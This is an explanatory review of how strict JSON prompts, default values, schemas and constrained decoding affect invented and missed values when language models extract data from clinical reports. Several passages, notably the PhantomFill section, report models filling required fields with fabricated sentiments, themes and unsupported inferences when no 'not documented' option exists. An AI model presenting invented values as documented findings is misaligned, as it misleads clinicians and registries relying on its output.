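# Strict JSON prompts and default values in clinical data extraction: effects on invented and missed information

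## What a strict extraction prompt asks for, and how its output can be wrong

Clinical data extraction means filling named fields, such as tumour size or smoking status, from the free text of medical records. Doctors dictate or type much of what they record as prose, but a cancer registry or research study needs the same facts in rows and columns. For a long time, hospitals either paid people to read the notes and type in the values, or built software around rules that fitted one kind of note. Large language models, which are programs that generate text, take their instructions in ordinary language, so the same model can process a liver pathology report and then a brain scan report. Only the prompt, the text that contains the instructions, has to change.

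Suppose a pathologist writes the following report, which is invented and shorter than most real ones:

> Liver, segment 6: wedge resection. One metastasis of colorectal adenocarcinoma, 23 mm across. The tumour comes to within 4 mm of the cut surface. No vascular invasion. The surrounding liver shows moderate steatosis.

In plain words, a surgeon has cut a wedge of liver out of a patient whose bowel cancer had spread there, and the rest of the liver is fatty. A registry wants seven facts about each such patient. A correct extraction looks like this:

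```json
{
  "Specimen type": "Resection",
  "Liver segments": ["6"],
  "Tumour size (mm)": 23,
  "Surgical margin (mm)": 4,
  "Vascular invasion": "No",
  "Tumour grade": "Not specified",
  "Chemotherapy before surgery": "Not specified"
}
```

The notation is JSON, short for JavaScript Object Notation. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines an object as a set of name/value pairs between curly brackets. A value may be a string (text in quotation marks), a number, true, false, null, an array (an ordered list in square brackets) or another object. The type affects how other software can use the value. A program can average 23 with other numbers, but "23" in quotation marks is text. JSON has few grammar rules, but they are strict. Commas go between pairs, so a comma after the last pair is an error, as is an introductory sentence before the opening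 bracket.

A schema specifies which fields the object must have, their types and their permitted values. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in the draft internet standard *JSON Schema*, treat a schema as a grammar, a list of rules for accepting or rejecting any piece of JSON. They call the program that applies the rules a validator. A schema for the invented report would require a number for tumour size and one of "Yes", "No" and "Not specified" for vascular invasion. The standard's keyword for such a closed list is "enum", which JSON Schema's *Enumerated and constant values* explains as a finite set of acceptable values. Closed lists stop "no", "absent" and "none seen" from appearing as three different entries in one column.

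### The four rules

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction from Narrative Medical Reports* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) prints its prompts almost in full, which few papers do. The study tested 15 open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own machines, on pathology and radiology reports from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. The six extraction tasks ranged from four fields about liver surgery to more than twenty about a brain scan. In every task, the prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning opened with the same system instructions. They describe the model as a medical data extraction system that "ONLY outputs valid JSON" and give four rules. The rest of the prompt contains a description of each field (its type, usually its permitted values, and its default), followed by a blank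 template to fill in, in some versions one or more worked examples, and then the report itself.

Spaanderman and colleagues state that the purpose of the whole prompt is consistent extraction and strict JSON formatting. They do not justify each rule separately, but it is not hard to infer what each would prevent.

Rule 1 tells the model to "ALWAYS begin and end your response with" JSON markers. The markers are three backticks, with the word "json" after the opening set, a convention for setting off code inside other text. Models trained for conversation tend to open with a remark such as "Here is the extracted data", and the markers let a program find the JSON object and discard the rest. They are not part of JSON, and other developers forbid them. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation project for clinical language models in Brazilian Portuguese, includes a prompt that requires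 a bare JSON object with "no prose, no markdown fences". Either convention works if the receiving program is written to handle it.

Rule 2 is "Use EXACT field names and structure provided". A database that looks up "Tumour size (mm)" will not find a value stored under "tumor_size", so renaming a field in practice loses its information. The rule also requires every field in the template to appear in the output, even when the pathologist wrote nothing to put in it.

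Under Rule 3, the model must "use the specified default for that field" where a value is "missing or not mentioned". This gives the model one approved way to fill a field that has no answer. Without such a rule, different outputs might contain null, "N/A", a short apology or a guess. In the six tasks, the defaults include blank text, an empty list, "missing", "Not specified" and, for one brain-scan field, the number 0. The model has to write these itself. Under the draft by Dusseault and colleagues, a schema's keywords must not modify the data during validation, so a validator will not fill in a default that the model has left out. Of the four rules, this one bears most directly on invented values. It is also the only one that the model cannot follow without reading the note, because the model has to decide whether the information is there.

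Rule 4 bans commentary: "NEVER add commentary, explanations, or deviate from the output structure". Like the markers, the ban is partly there because stray sentences break the software that reads the output. But it also prevents the model from recording doubt. A human abstractor who is unsure whether "cut surface" means the surgical margin can write a query beside the value. Under the ban, the model can return either 4 or the default, and neither shows that the report was unclear. For prompts that ask the model to reason step by step, Spaanderman and colleagues use a six-rule version in which the reasoning comes first and the ban applies only to the final JSON.

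The printed templates and worked examples do not always follow the strict format themselves. The blank template for the liver surgery task has a comma after its last field, which Bray's JSON grammar does not allow, though some parsers tolerate it. The worked example for the same task returns a surgical margin as the text "10", although Spaanderman and colleagues class that field as numeric. Their melanoma example gives the subtype as "spindle cell melanoma" and the specimen type as "Excision", neither of which is on the closed list for its field. It also adds a "Quality Check" field that is not in the template and contains commentary, which rule 4 forbids. The permitted answers for subtype were four other subtypes and "Not specified", so any answer from the list would have either given a false diagnosis or left out the true one.

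### What can happen to a single field

How an output can be wrong depends on whether the note gives the information. That leaves five possible outcomes for a field.

| The note | The output | Outcome | On the invented report |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives the information | the right value | correct | tumour size: 23 |
| gives the information | a different value | wrong | tumour size: 4, which is the margin |
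| gives the information | blank, null or the default | omission | surgical margin: "Not specified" |
| is silent | the default | correct default | tumour grade: "Not specified" |
| is silent | anything else | fabricated value | tumour grade: "G2" |

The omission in the table is easy to make because the pathologist never used the word "margin". Vascular invasion could also be omitted. "No vascular invasion" is a finding, just as a "Yes" would be, and an output of "Not specified" loses it. The schema in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) separates negative findings from missing information. Each of 17 fields takes "yes" if the note affirms the feature, "no" if it explicitly negates it, and "not_documented" if it doesn't mention it.

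Some fabricated values are easier for a reader to catch than others. The only basis for the "G2" in the table is that intermediate grades are common in this cancer. For the last field, chemotherapy before surgery, the report contains related evidence. The pathologist wrote nothing about chemotherapy but did describe a fatty liver (steatosis). Patients with bowel cancer in the liver often have chemotherapy before an operation, and some of the drugs make the liver fatty. A model could infer "Yes" from these facts, as a doctor might. That "Yes" would be an unsupported inference, meaning a fabricated value that the model guessed from related facts in the note. This kind is harder to catch because someone checking the record against the report will find the steatosis and may accept the value. The guess may even be true of the patient, but it still counts as fabricated because extraction should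 record only what the note states. If a registry records such guesses as documented treatment, analyses of its data will find associations that the model had already assumed.

Some inferences are supported by the report, and it takes care to distinguish them from those that are not. In their melanoma example, Spaanderman and colleagues infer from "dermal invasion present" that the answer for in situ melanoma is "No", which is sound because an in situ tumour is by definition one that has not invaded. They are also cautious about multiple primary melanomas, answering "Not specified" rather than "No" when the report describes only one lesion. They are less careful in their brain-scan example, where they record no abnormality on susceptibility-weighted imaging because there are no microbleeds, although this type of scan can show other abnormalities. Such examples teach a model how far it may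 infer, so whoever writes them is setting a policy on inference, perhaps without noticing.

Publications also define the terms differently, so a rate of omission is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. In *ExtractBench*, a benchmark for turning PDF documents into JSON, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) count a hallucination when the reference answer is null and the model supplies a value. They count an omission when the reference answer has a value and the model's output lacks the field entirely. Under rules 2 and 3 every field should be present, so an omission takes the form of a default. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) also counts lost detail as omission, as when the input specifies "ceftriaxone 1 g q24h" and the output is "antibiotic given". In the table above, that would be a wrong value, or at best an imprecise one.

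### Valid JSON and true values

Output can fit the schema and still be wrong. One extraction from the invented report gives a tumour size of 4, a margin of 23, a grade of "G2" and "Yes" for chemotherapy. Every field name is correct, every numeric field holds a number and every choice comes from its closed list. The object is as valid as the correct one, though four of its seven values are false or unsupported. Dusseault and colleagues specify that a validation keyword must accept or reject data based only on the schema and the data itself, so a validator cannot check the values against the pathologist's report. They allow that a separate system might check the data against outside sources, but leave it out of the standard.

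The gap between valid and correct output can be very large. Ferguson and colleagues gave six leading models 35 documents, including company filings, loan agreements and CVs, and compared the results with human annotations. On one of the five kinds of document, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON that fitted the schema, but only 12.5% of the fields passed the content check. Invalid outputs count as failures in the second figure, but only 10% of outputs were invalid, so they can explain only a small part of the shortfall. None of the documents was clinical, so the figure should not be applied to pathology reports, but the same kind of error can go undetected there because a validator doesn't have access to the source document.

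Some software vendors' vocabulary makes it easier to confuse valid output with correct output. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation for a feature that holds a model to a developer's schema, says developers need not worry about the model omitting a required key or "hallucinating an invalid enum value". Both assurances concern only the output's form. The model can still omit clinical information by filling the required key with a default value, and it can still invent a "G2" that the schema allows.

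### Why fewer inventions may mean more omissions

The rule about defaults is the natural remedy for fabricated values, but it may also increase omissions, because it in effect raises the amount of evidence a model needs before it writes a value instead of the default. This can only help with tumour grade, which the invented report doesn't mention, but it may lose the true value for the surgical margin, where the evidence is a phrase about the cut surface. Diagnostic tests involve the same trade-off, since moving the cut-off to reduce false alarms increases missed cases. A model could avoid all fabrication by always returning the default, which would make it useless, or avoid all omissions by always supplying a value, which would mean inventing one for every field the report doesn't mention.

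This trade-off is likely but not inevitable. A better field description, such as "shortest distance from tumour to cut surface", might help the model extract the margin without encouraging it to guess about chemotherapy, and a more capable model might distinguish the two cases without that help. How much harm a given rule does therefore has to be tested, and may vary with the model and the field.

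How much each error matters depends on how the data are used. Ferguson and colleagues observe that hallucination puts false information into a system while omission loses true information. Invented treatments may be the more serious error in a study of chemotherapy outcomes, and missed findings in a search for patients who need urgent follow-up. *Beyond English benchmarks* is stricter about hallucination than omission. A second model checks each extracted case for fabricated content and, separately, for missing details, but a case counts as valid if it has an accuracy score of at least 0.85 and no hallucination, with no requirement for completeness.

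The output alone cannot show whether the four rules reduce fabricated values or how many omissions they cause. "Not specified" could mean that the pathologist left out the grade or that the model overlooked it. An overall accuracy score is not much better, because it counts both types of error the same way. On the example report, one prompt could miss the margin and another could fabricate the chemotherapy, and both would score six out of seven. To measure a rule's effect on each type of error, someone has to run the same notes with and without the rule, and read those notes to establish which fields had an answer.

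## Imposing the schema: a request in the prompt or a constraint on the decoder

The four rules are requests that a model may not follow. A developer who relies on them runs each output through a parser, which turns JSON text into data and stops at a syntax error, and then through a validator. If either check fails, the developer has to repair the output, regenerate it or do without the record.

Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is still writing. At every step, a program attached to the model blocks any token that would break the schema. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) applies the method, with a JSON schema, to reports of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The prompt is still needed to explain what each field means, because blocking tokens controls only the field's form.

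### How requested JSON fails in clinical work

The largest set of figures on clinical notes comes from Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*. They gave 105 notes from a critical care database to seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When the prompt asked for all the data in a note, a standard parser accepted between 59.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 100% (Phi-4) of the JSON outputs. When it asked only for medications, symptoms or demographics, the range was 94.4% to 100%. A strict extraction prompt also requires the right field names and accurate values, but these prompts set no schema, so any field names were accepted, and nobody checked the values against the notes.

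Many of the errors came from ordinary clinical shorthand. JSON doesn't accept a blood pressure of 128/68 or a dose of 300mg as a number, so both need quotation marks, which the models often left out. The models also dropped commas between fields and wrote drug names without field names. In 31 cases, the software could find no JSON object to extract, and all of those outputs had fallen into endless repetition. One kept repeating "Hepatic dysfunction". Another repetitive output that Neveditsin and colleagues print also contains unsupported inferences, such as fever or chills "not explicitly stated but implied by" a white cell count.

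A parser normally accepts or rejects an object as a whole, so one runaway list can lose every field the model filled correctly. If the receiving system then stores blanks, the formatting failure is recorded as a row of omissions.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (Hartnett, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mixture on a much smaller scale. Two doctors wrote five fictional notes, and five models had to return each one in a fixed JSON structure. DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 consistently put code fences (the backtick markers of rule 1) around their answers. Some models added helpful remarks, and Llama 3.2 left several commas out of two responses. Only Mistral returned clean JSON every time. Twenty-five outputs are too few to give useful rates, but the failures varied widely even on short notes.

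A line of software can strip a code fence, but the output often still fails validation. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) requested JSON from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on general-knowledge and financial questions, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed validation. Fences accounted for 681 of the failures. Once Verma removed the fence, only 48.0% of those outputs passed, and most of the others had a field that exceeded its length limit. The parser had stopped at the fence, so an error log would have shown only the first fault. None of the text was clinical, but a hospital's parser would also stop at the fence and miss any later faults.

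### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Constrained decoding inserts a few operations before the pick:

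1. From the schema and the text so far, the software lists the tokens that may come next.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
3. It adds up the probabilities that remain.
4. It divides each remaining probability by that sum, so that together they make 1 again. This is renormalisation.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the result as a formula. Leaving out their separate symbol for any reasoning that comes before the answer, it is

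$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, including the note, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the token at step *t*, and *s<sub><t</sub>* is the text before it. *V<sub>C</sub>* is the set of permitted tokens. The bold 1 equals one for a permitted token and zero for any other. *Z<sub>t</sub>* is the sum from operation 3.

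Consider the liver report again, with invented probabilities. At the first token, the model gives 0.70 to an opening bracket, 0.25 to a code fence and 0.05 to "Here". Only the bracket is legal, so *Z* is 0.70 and the bracket's new probability is 0.70 / 0.70 = 1. Later, in the numeric field for tumour size, the model gives 0.72 to 23, 0.08 to 4 (the margin) and 0.20 to a quotation mark, which would begin a text value. The mask removes the quotation mark, so *Z* is 0.80 and the probabilities of the two numbers rise to 0.90 and 0.10. The wrong number's probability rises in the same proportion as the right one's because both are legal.

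### What enforcement achieves in practice

When Hartnett and colleagues switched on the structured-output setting of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, the malformed JSON disappeared. But one model, gpt-oss, returned nothing, and two others, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, became worse at copying the doctor's note word for word into the field reserved for it.

Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, enforced the schema on a larger scale, on 3,253 Chinese medicine records of patients with respiratory disease. For each of 35 symptoms, the model had to answer "present", "absent" or "not mentioned". In a trial on 21 cases, two of the three models produced valid JSON every time and the third 90% of the time. On the full set, the rates ranged from 96.0% to 100%. In the trial, some of Phi-4's outputs had a code fence despite the constraint, and they counted as valid only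 after the team stripped it. A mask applied to the whole output would have made a fence impossible, so the mask can't have been active throughout those outputs. Luo and colleagues don't explain why.

Even a mask that works as intended guarantees only that the text so far could still become valid JSON, not that the model will finish it. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, which used 433 sentences from published case reports. JSON allows blank space between its elements, so the mask did not stop one model in a preliminary run from producing blank space up to the length limit on 334 of the sentences. After the team prohibited optional blank space, three of their nine models still hit the limit on 90 to 159 sentences each.

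The decoding software may also reject the schema. Ferguson and colleagues repeated their 210 extractions from business documents and CVs using model providers' structured-output modes, and the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. Each mode supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, and all the providers rejected the CV schema. Simply requesting the schema in the prompt had produced 26 valid CV extractions, so these rejections explain most of the drop.

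Weak models may produce valid JSON only when the decoder enforces the schema. In *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, models compressed to run on local hardware never produced valid JSON from the prompt alone. Most of the larger models did so without enforcement, but extracted slightly more accurately with it.

Han and colleagues provide the best clinical test of whether enforcement changes the medical content, because they used the same prompt with and without the mask. The models had to find medical expressions in each sentence and assign each one of 109 labels. They were scored on F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) and recall (the share of true items that the model finds) on a scale from 0 to 1. For seven of the nine models, enforcement changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008. These seven had few formatting failures to correct,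 since even without the mask each gave a recoverable list for at least 422 of the 433 sentences.

For Med42-70B, one of the seven models, the mask removed some wrong entries but did almost nothing about omissions, which were by far the larger problem. Without the mask, the model used 569 labels that were not on the list. Making such labels impossible raised precision from 0.296 to 0.338, but recall only from 0.088 to 0.090.

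The other two models normally write out their reasoning before answering, and a mask over the whole output prevented that. One model's score fell from 0.150 to zero. When the team let it reason freely and constrained only the final answer, it scored 0.172.

### Why masking should not make a correct answer less likely

The small changes for the seven ordinary models are roughly what the mathematics predicts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, masking cannot lower a model's expected accuracy. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Under the mask, each of those is divided by its own *Z*, so for a correct answer *Y\** that the schema permits,

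$$P_C(Y^* \mid x) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x)}{Z_1 \cdot Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^* \mid x)$$

Every *Z* is a sum of probabilities, so none is greater than 1, and neither is their product. Dividing by the product therefore either raises the probability of the correct answer or leaves it unchanged. In the liver example, if all other steps are certain, the correct object has a probability of 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.504 before masking. The product of the two *Z* values is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so masking raises the probability to 0.504 / 0.56 = 0.90. If the model would never have broken the format, every *Z* on the path is 1 and the mask has no effect.

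The proof requires the prompt, the expected output format and any prior reasoning to be the same in both conditions. It also requires the schema to allow the correct answer, a condition the paper calls the soundness of the constraint.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the claim on eleven open models with mathematics problems and a puzzle that asks for the last letter of each of several names. On school mathematics, Gemma 2 9B produced parseable JSON 0.2% of the time when the prompt requested it and 100% of the time when the decoder enforced it. Enforcement had no effect where a model already followed the format. Qwen3-8B stayed at 75.6% correct on the four-name version of the puzzle, and improved to 79.6% only when the schema also required exactly four letters, which helped because the correct answer has four letters.

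*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested schema enforcement on synthetic tasks with small models, mostly under 3 billion parameters. In the main set of tests, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but had a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The drop in correct answers is less serious than it sounds, because many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in broken JSON. Counting only correct answers that software could use, the share was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it.

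The result of a second task is harder to dismiss. A 1.5-billion-parameter model turned meeting requests into calendar entries, and its accuracy dropped from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement, even though all its outputs were valid either way. Nearly all the errors were in the duration. For example, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one.

The theorem rules out a drop of that size when the mask permits every output that counted as correct without it, so one of the conditions must have failed. The mask may have excluded the spacing or field order in which the model would have written the correct entry, or the prompt or software may have differed in some other way. Ray doesn't isolate the cause, but did find that another model's accuracy depended on which decoding software enforced the schema. Nguyen and colleagues recognise the same problem with code fences. If the receiving program would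 accept fenced JSON, a mask that blocks the fence blocks a correct output, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem is sound, but a hospital can't assume its software meets the conditions.

### When the note is silent

The most important condition for fabricated values is that the schema must allow the correct answer. Every mathematics problem in these tests has a numerical answer, and every name has a last letter. But for many fields in clinical extraction, the correct output is that the note gives no information. If a required field accepts no escape value, the schema excludes that answer and the proof does not apply.

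Suppose the registry adds a field for the result of a hepatitis B test, which the liver report doesn't mention, so the correct value is null. Suppose also that the model assigns most of the probability to null, and that each possible value is a single token. The probabilities are again hypothetical.

| Value | Before masking | Schema without null | Schema with null |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
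| "positive" | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| "negative" | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Without null in the schema, the permitted values have a total probability of 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. Dividing by 0.10 gives 0.60 for "positive" and 0.40 for "negative". The chance of a fabricated value rises from 10% to 100%, although the model's original probabilities are the same. If the software always picks the most probable token, it will record "positive" for this patient. With null in the schema, all three values are permitted, *Z* is 1, and the probabilities don't change.

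When a mask blocks a word, a model can sometimes give the same answer with another word. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but blocked those two words and permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". The models still classified 76.0% to 85.8% of the reviews correctly, 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points below their unconstrained scores. The hepatitis field has no such substitute, because neither "positive" nor "negative" can mean "not mentioned".

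If the prompt only requests JSON, the model can still break the schema and return null. The validator will reject that record, and the developer may then notice that the schema has no place for a common answer. Under constrained decoding, the same uncertainty produces a valid "positive", which no format check will catch.

The arithmetic shows which values can appear in the output, but not which ones real models choose. A model might give "positive" a probability of 0.90 even when null is available, in which case adding null to the schema would barely help. The prompt can also shift the probabilities before masking, for instance by telling the model that null is an acceptable answer. Experiments are needed to measure how often models invent values for required fields, with and without an escape value.

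## Required fields: when the schema leaves no way to say that information is missing

The probabilities in the hepatitis example were hypothetical, but Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, ran a similar experiment on thirteen models. Each model received a question and material that did not contain the answer, and had to respond in prose, in JSON with an escape value, and in JSON without one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer in 2% of the prose trials, none of the JSON trials with an escape value, and all of the JSON trials without one. The results for the other models are less clear-cut, and none of the text was clinical.

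### Questions that the input cannot answer

Usman generated 40 social media posts on subjects such as health claims, parenting and finance. Each post came with its number of likes and replies (one had 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but not the text of any reply. The model had to describe how people were reacting. Because it could not see the replies, any definite description was a fabricated value, so nobody had to judge each case separately.

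The post and the question stayed the same while the answer format changed:

- In prose, the model wrote two to four sentences and could simply say that there was no evidence.
- In JSON with an escape value, the closed lists included "insufficient_evidence", and the text fields and arrays accepted null.
- In JSON without an escape value, the model had to pick a sentiment from a closed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote.

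Usman labels the last format "required", but a required field can still accept an escape value. For example, tumour grade is required in the liver template, and "Not specified" is one of its permitted answers. In the main tests, the schema was only a request in the prompt, so a model could still break it.

The study introduces two metrics. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs that give a definite value for an unanswerable field when the format has no escape value. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100% minus the same share when the format has an escape value. A short program can compute both by comparing the output with a list of escape values. Both metrics count whole outputs rather than fields and count a refusal as a success. A model that refuses to produce any JSON therefore scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, even though the receiving software gets nothing to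 store.

Prose is harder to score than JSON, so Usman used another language model to judge it. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61. Because the prose and JSON columns below were scored differently, small differences between them mean little.

### Thirteen models in three formats

The table shows the percentage of outputs with fabricated values. Each percentage is based on 40 trials, except the two JSON percentages for Opus, which are based on 53.

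| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON without escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused all 40) |
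| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

In order of their rates with the escape value, the first nine models are open-weight and small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines. The last four are commercial.

The GPT-5.5 results are the clearest evidence that a schema can cause fabrication. The 95% confidence interval for the fabrication rate is 0% to 9% with the escape value and 91% to 100% without it, so chance cannot explain the difference. The model evidently detected that the replies were missing, because it reported this in prose and used the escape value every time it had one. Without that option, it described opinion as "mixed", for example, and listed three themes from replies that did not exist. The arithmetic of the hepatitis example does not apply here, because no mask enforced the format and GPT-5.5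 followed it anyway.

The table gives much less support to the paper's general claim that "the form itself causes hallucination". The nine open-weight models already fabricated in 91% of prose trials on average, so the schema without an escape value could add only 9 percentage points. Three of them fabricated in every prose trial. The format made a large difference to only one model, Gemma 4 e4B, which rose from 65% to 100%, and a moderate difference to Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 26B. For most of these models, the main problem was the question itself, and a hospital would have gained little by switching from JSON to prose.

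Usman also writes that all nine open-weight models "ignore" the escape value, but this is wrong for Gemma 4 26B. With the escape value, that model fabricated in 24 of 40 trials (60%, interval 45% to 74%), compared with 100% without it (91% to 100%) and 88% in prose. That is still a poor result. The claim is fair for six of the other models, which fabricated in every trial that offered the escape value, and nearly fair for Phi-4 and Gemma 4 e4B. Barali and Paudel (2026) repeat Usman's wording in the literature summary of *Padding to k*, a study of minimum list lengths.

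Usman recommends software that flags every required closed list without an escape value. This check would have missed the 100% results that six models produced with an escape value in the schema, so Usman is also wrong to say it would have caught every 100% result in the paper. The check is still worth having for a model like GPT-5.5.

### Models that refused the format

The three Claude models, made by Anthropic, responded differently to the impossible schema. In all 40 trials, Haiku explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated values in about seven. Sonnet fabricated values 90% of the time, whether or not the schema offered an escape value.

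A refusal of this kind breaks the software that reads the output, a problem Usman calls the "refusal tax". For a registry, though, a failed record may be better than an invented one, because the failure appears in a log and someone can go back to the note. The danger is a system that retries after a failure until it receives valid JSON.

Haiku's results also complicate the advice to add an escape value. Haiku produced no fabricated values and no usable records without one, but it fabricated values in 23 of 40 trials (58%) when one was available. The escape value seems to have made the form look possible to complete, and Haiku then filled in more than the evidence supported. A developer who added the escape value would have seen fewer parsing errors and might have thought the extraction had improved.

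Usman concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training rather than size, because the smallest and largest Claude models mostly refused while the middle one fabricated. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not examine the models' training. It also accessed the commercial models through Codex and Claude Code, the vendors' command-line programs, which may add their own instructions. Usman believes any hidden instructions would make the measured effect smaller, but this is hard to verify without seeing them.

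### The same test with a mask

To test whether the results depended on the models' freedom to refuse, Usman repeated the posts test with constrained decoding on five open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. Without an escape value, Qwen2.5 fabricated in 98% of trials and the other four in 100%. With an escape value, all five fabricated in 100%. The mask permitted "insufficient_evidence" in both closed lists and null in the other fields, so the models could have marked the information as missing, but they evidently gave invented values a higher probability.

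No model used the escape value for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction, but models returned it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical case, the model called the sentiment "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written and then returned "insufficient_evidence" for controversy. Usman takes this as a sign that the models can use the escape value but avoid it wherever it would replace an answer.

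That interpretation rests on only 12 values, nine from Qwen2.5 and three from Llama 3.1 8B. The other three models never used the escape value in any field, so their outputs can't show whether they recognised it. Controversy may also have been harder to guess than sentiment. The 12 values were correct, since the post gave no evidence about controversy either, and they would have kept 12 fabricated values out of a database that stores each field separately. The paper refers to 203 trials, but five models with 40 trials each make 200.

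The choice of models is a more serious limitation. All five had fabricated in at least 98% of trials when the prompt only requested the schema with an escape value. The experiment omitted Gemma 4 26B, the one open-weight model that often used the escape value, for hardware reasons. Usman excluded Gemma 4 e4B because its decoder returned empty output in 35 of 40 trials and had the same fault on posts with an answer. The experiment shows that a mask does not stop models that rarely use an escape value from fabricating. It does not show how a mask affects models that often use an escape value, or what Haiku would write if the decoder blocked its explanation.

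### Closed lists and free text

A second set of inputs is closer to ordinary data extraction. Usman generated 20 customer support tickets with details such as the length of the call, its priority and the number of earlier contacts. Each ticket contained only a note that nobody had transcribed the call in place of the customer's words. The schema had fields for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote.

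GPT-5.5 repeated its earlier pattern, with no fabrication in prose, none in JSON with an escape value and 100% in JSON without one. But the result for each field shows how much the 100% conceals:

| Field | Type | Fabricated by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | array | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | free text | 0 of 20 |

The model invented 23 of the 60 values (38%). The Coerced Fabrication Rate is 100% because a single invented value makes the whole output count as fabricated. The table contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard". The model invented no quotes and instead wrote "no quote available" in the text field.

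A model can write such a disclaimer in a text field, but not in a closed list that has no option for it. For example, a registry's tumour grade field that accepts any text can hold "not stated in the report", but if the field accepts only "G1", "G2" and "G3", every valid answer is a grade. Usman considers arrays with a minimum number of entries dangerous in the same way as closed lists, but GPT-5.5 invented information in three of 20 trials with such arrays, which suggests that it usually found a way to include a disclaimer there too.

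The invented sentiments were inferred from other details in the input. For example, GPT-5.5 labeled the customer "frustrated" based on a high priority and three earlier contacts. This is an unsupported inference, like the chemotherapy in the liver example.

Adding an escape value to a closed list is generally a better fix than replacing the list with free text. It keeps the spelling consistent and, for GPT-5.5 at least, removed the fabrication. Free text would again fill the database with different spellings of the same answer, and the evidence that models use it to disclose missing information comes from one capable model and 20 tickets. The smaller models in the constrained-decoding test never returned null for the representative reaction, even though the schema allowed it.

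The Claude models fabricated nothing on the tickets in any of the three formats. When the schema had no escape value, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. That object would fail validation against the requested schema, but software could recognise it more easily than it could interpret a paragraph of prose.

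Sonnet's results are the most surprising, since it had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials. Usman suggests that training may discourage a model from attributing words to an individual more than from characterising a crowd. The paper acknowledges that asking for a quote could also have made the fabrication more obvious. Whatever the reason, a model's low rate of invention on one kind of document did not predict its rate on another. A hospital should not assume that a model that rarely invents information when processing pathology reports will do equally well on discharge letters.

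### When the evidence is present

Usman also ran the tickets with the transcript included, to check that the models were not refusing everything. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models then filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so the refusals depended on the missing evidence.

The control for the social media posts is less informative. It adds three replies that all lean the same way, so a definite answer is correct. Usman says this would expose a model that uses the escape value too often, but reports only that the judge did not wrongly flag any prose answers as fabricated. The paper gives no omission rate for the schema with an escape value, so its results cover fabrication but not the omissions that may come with reducing it.

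### An instruction not to infer

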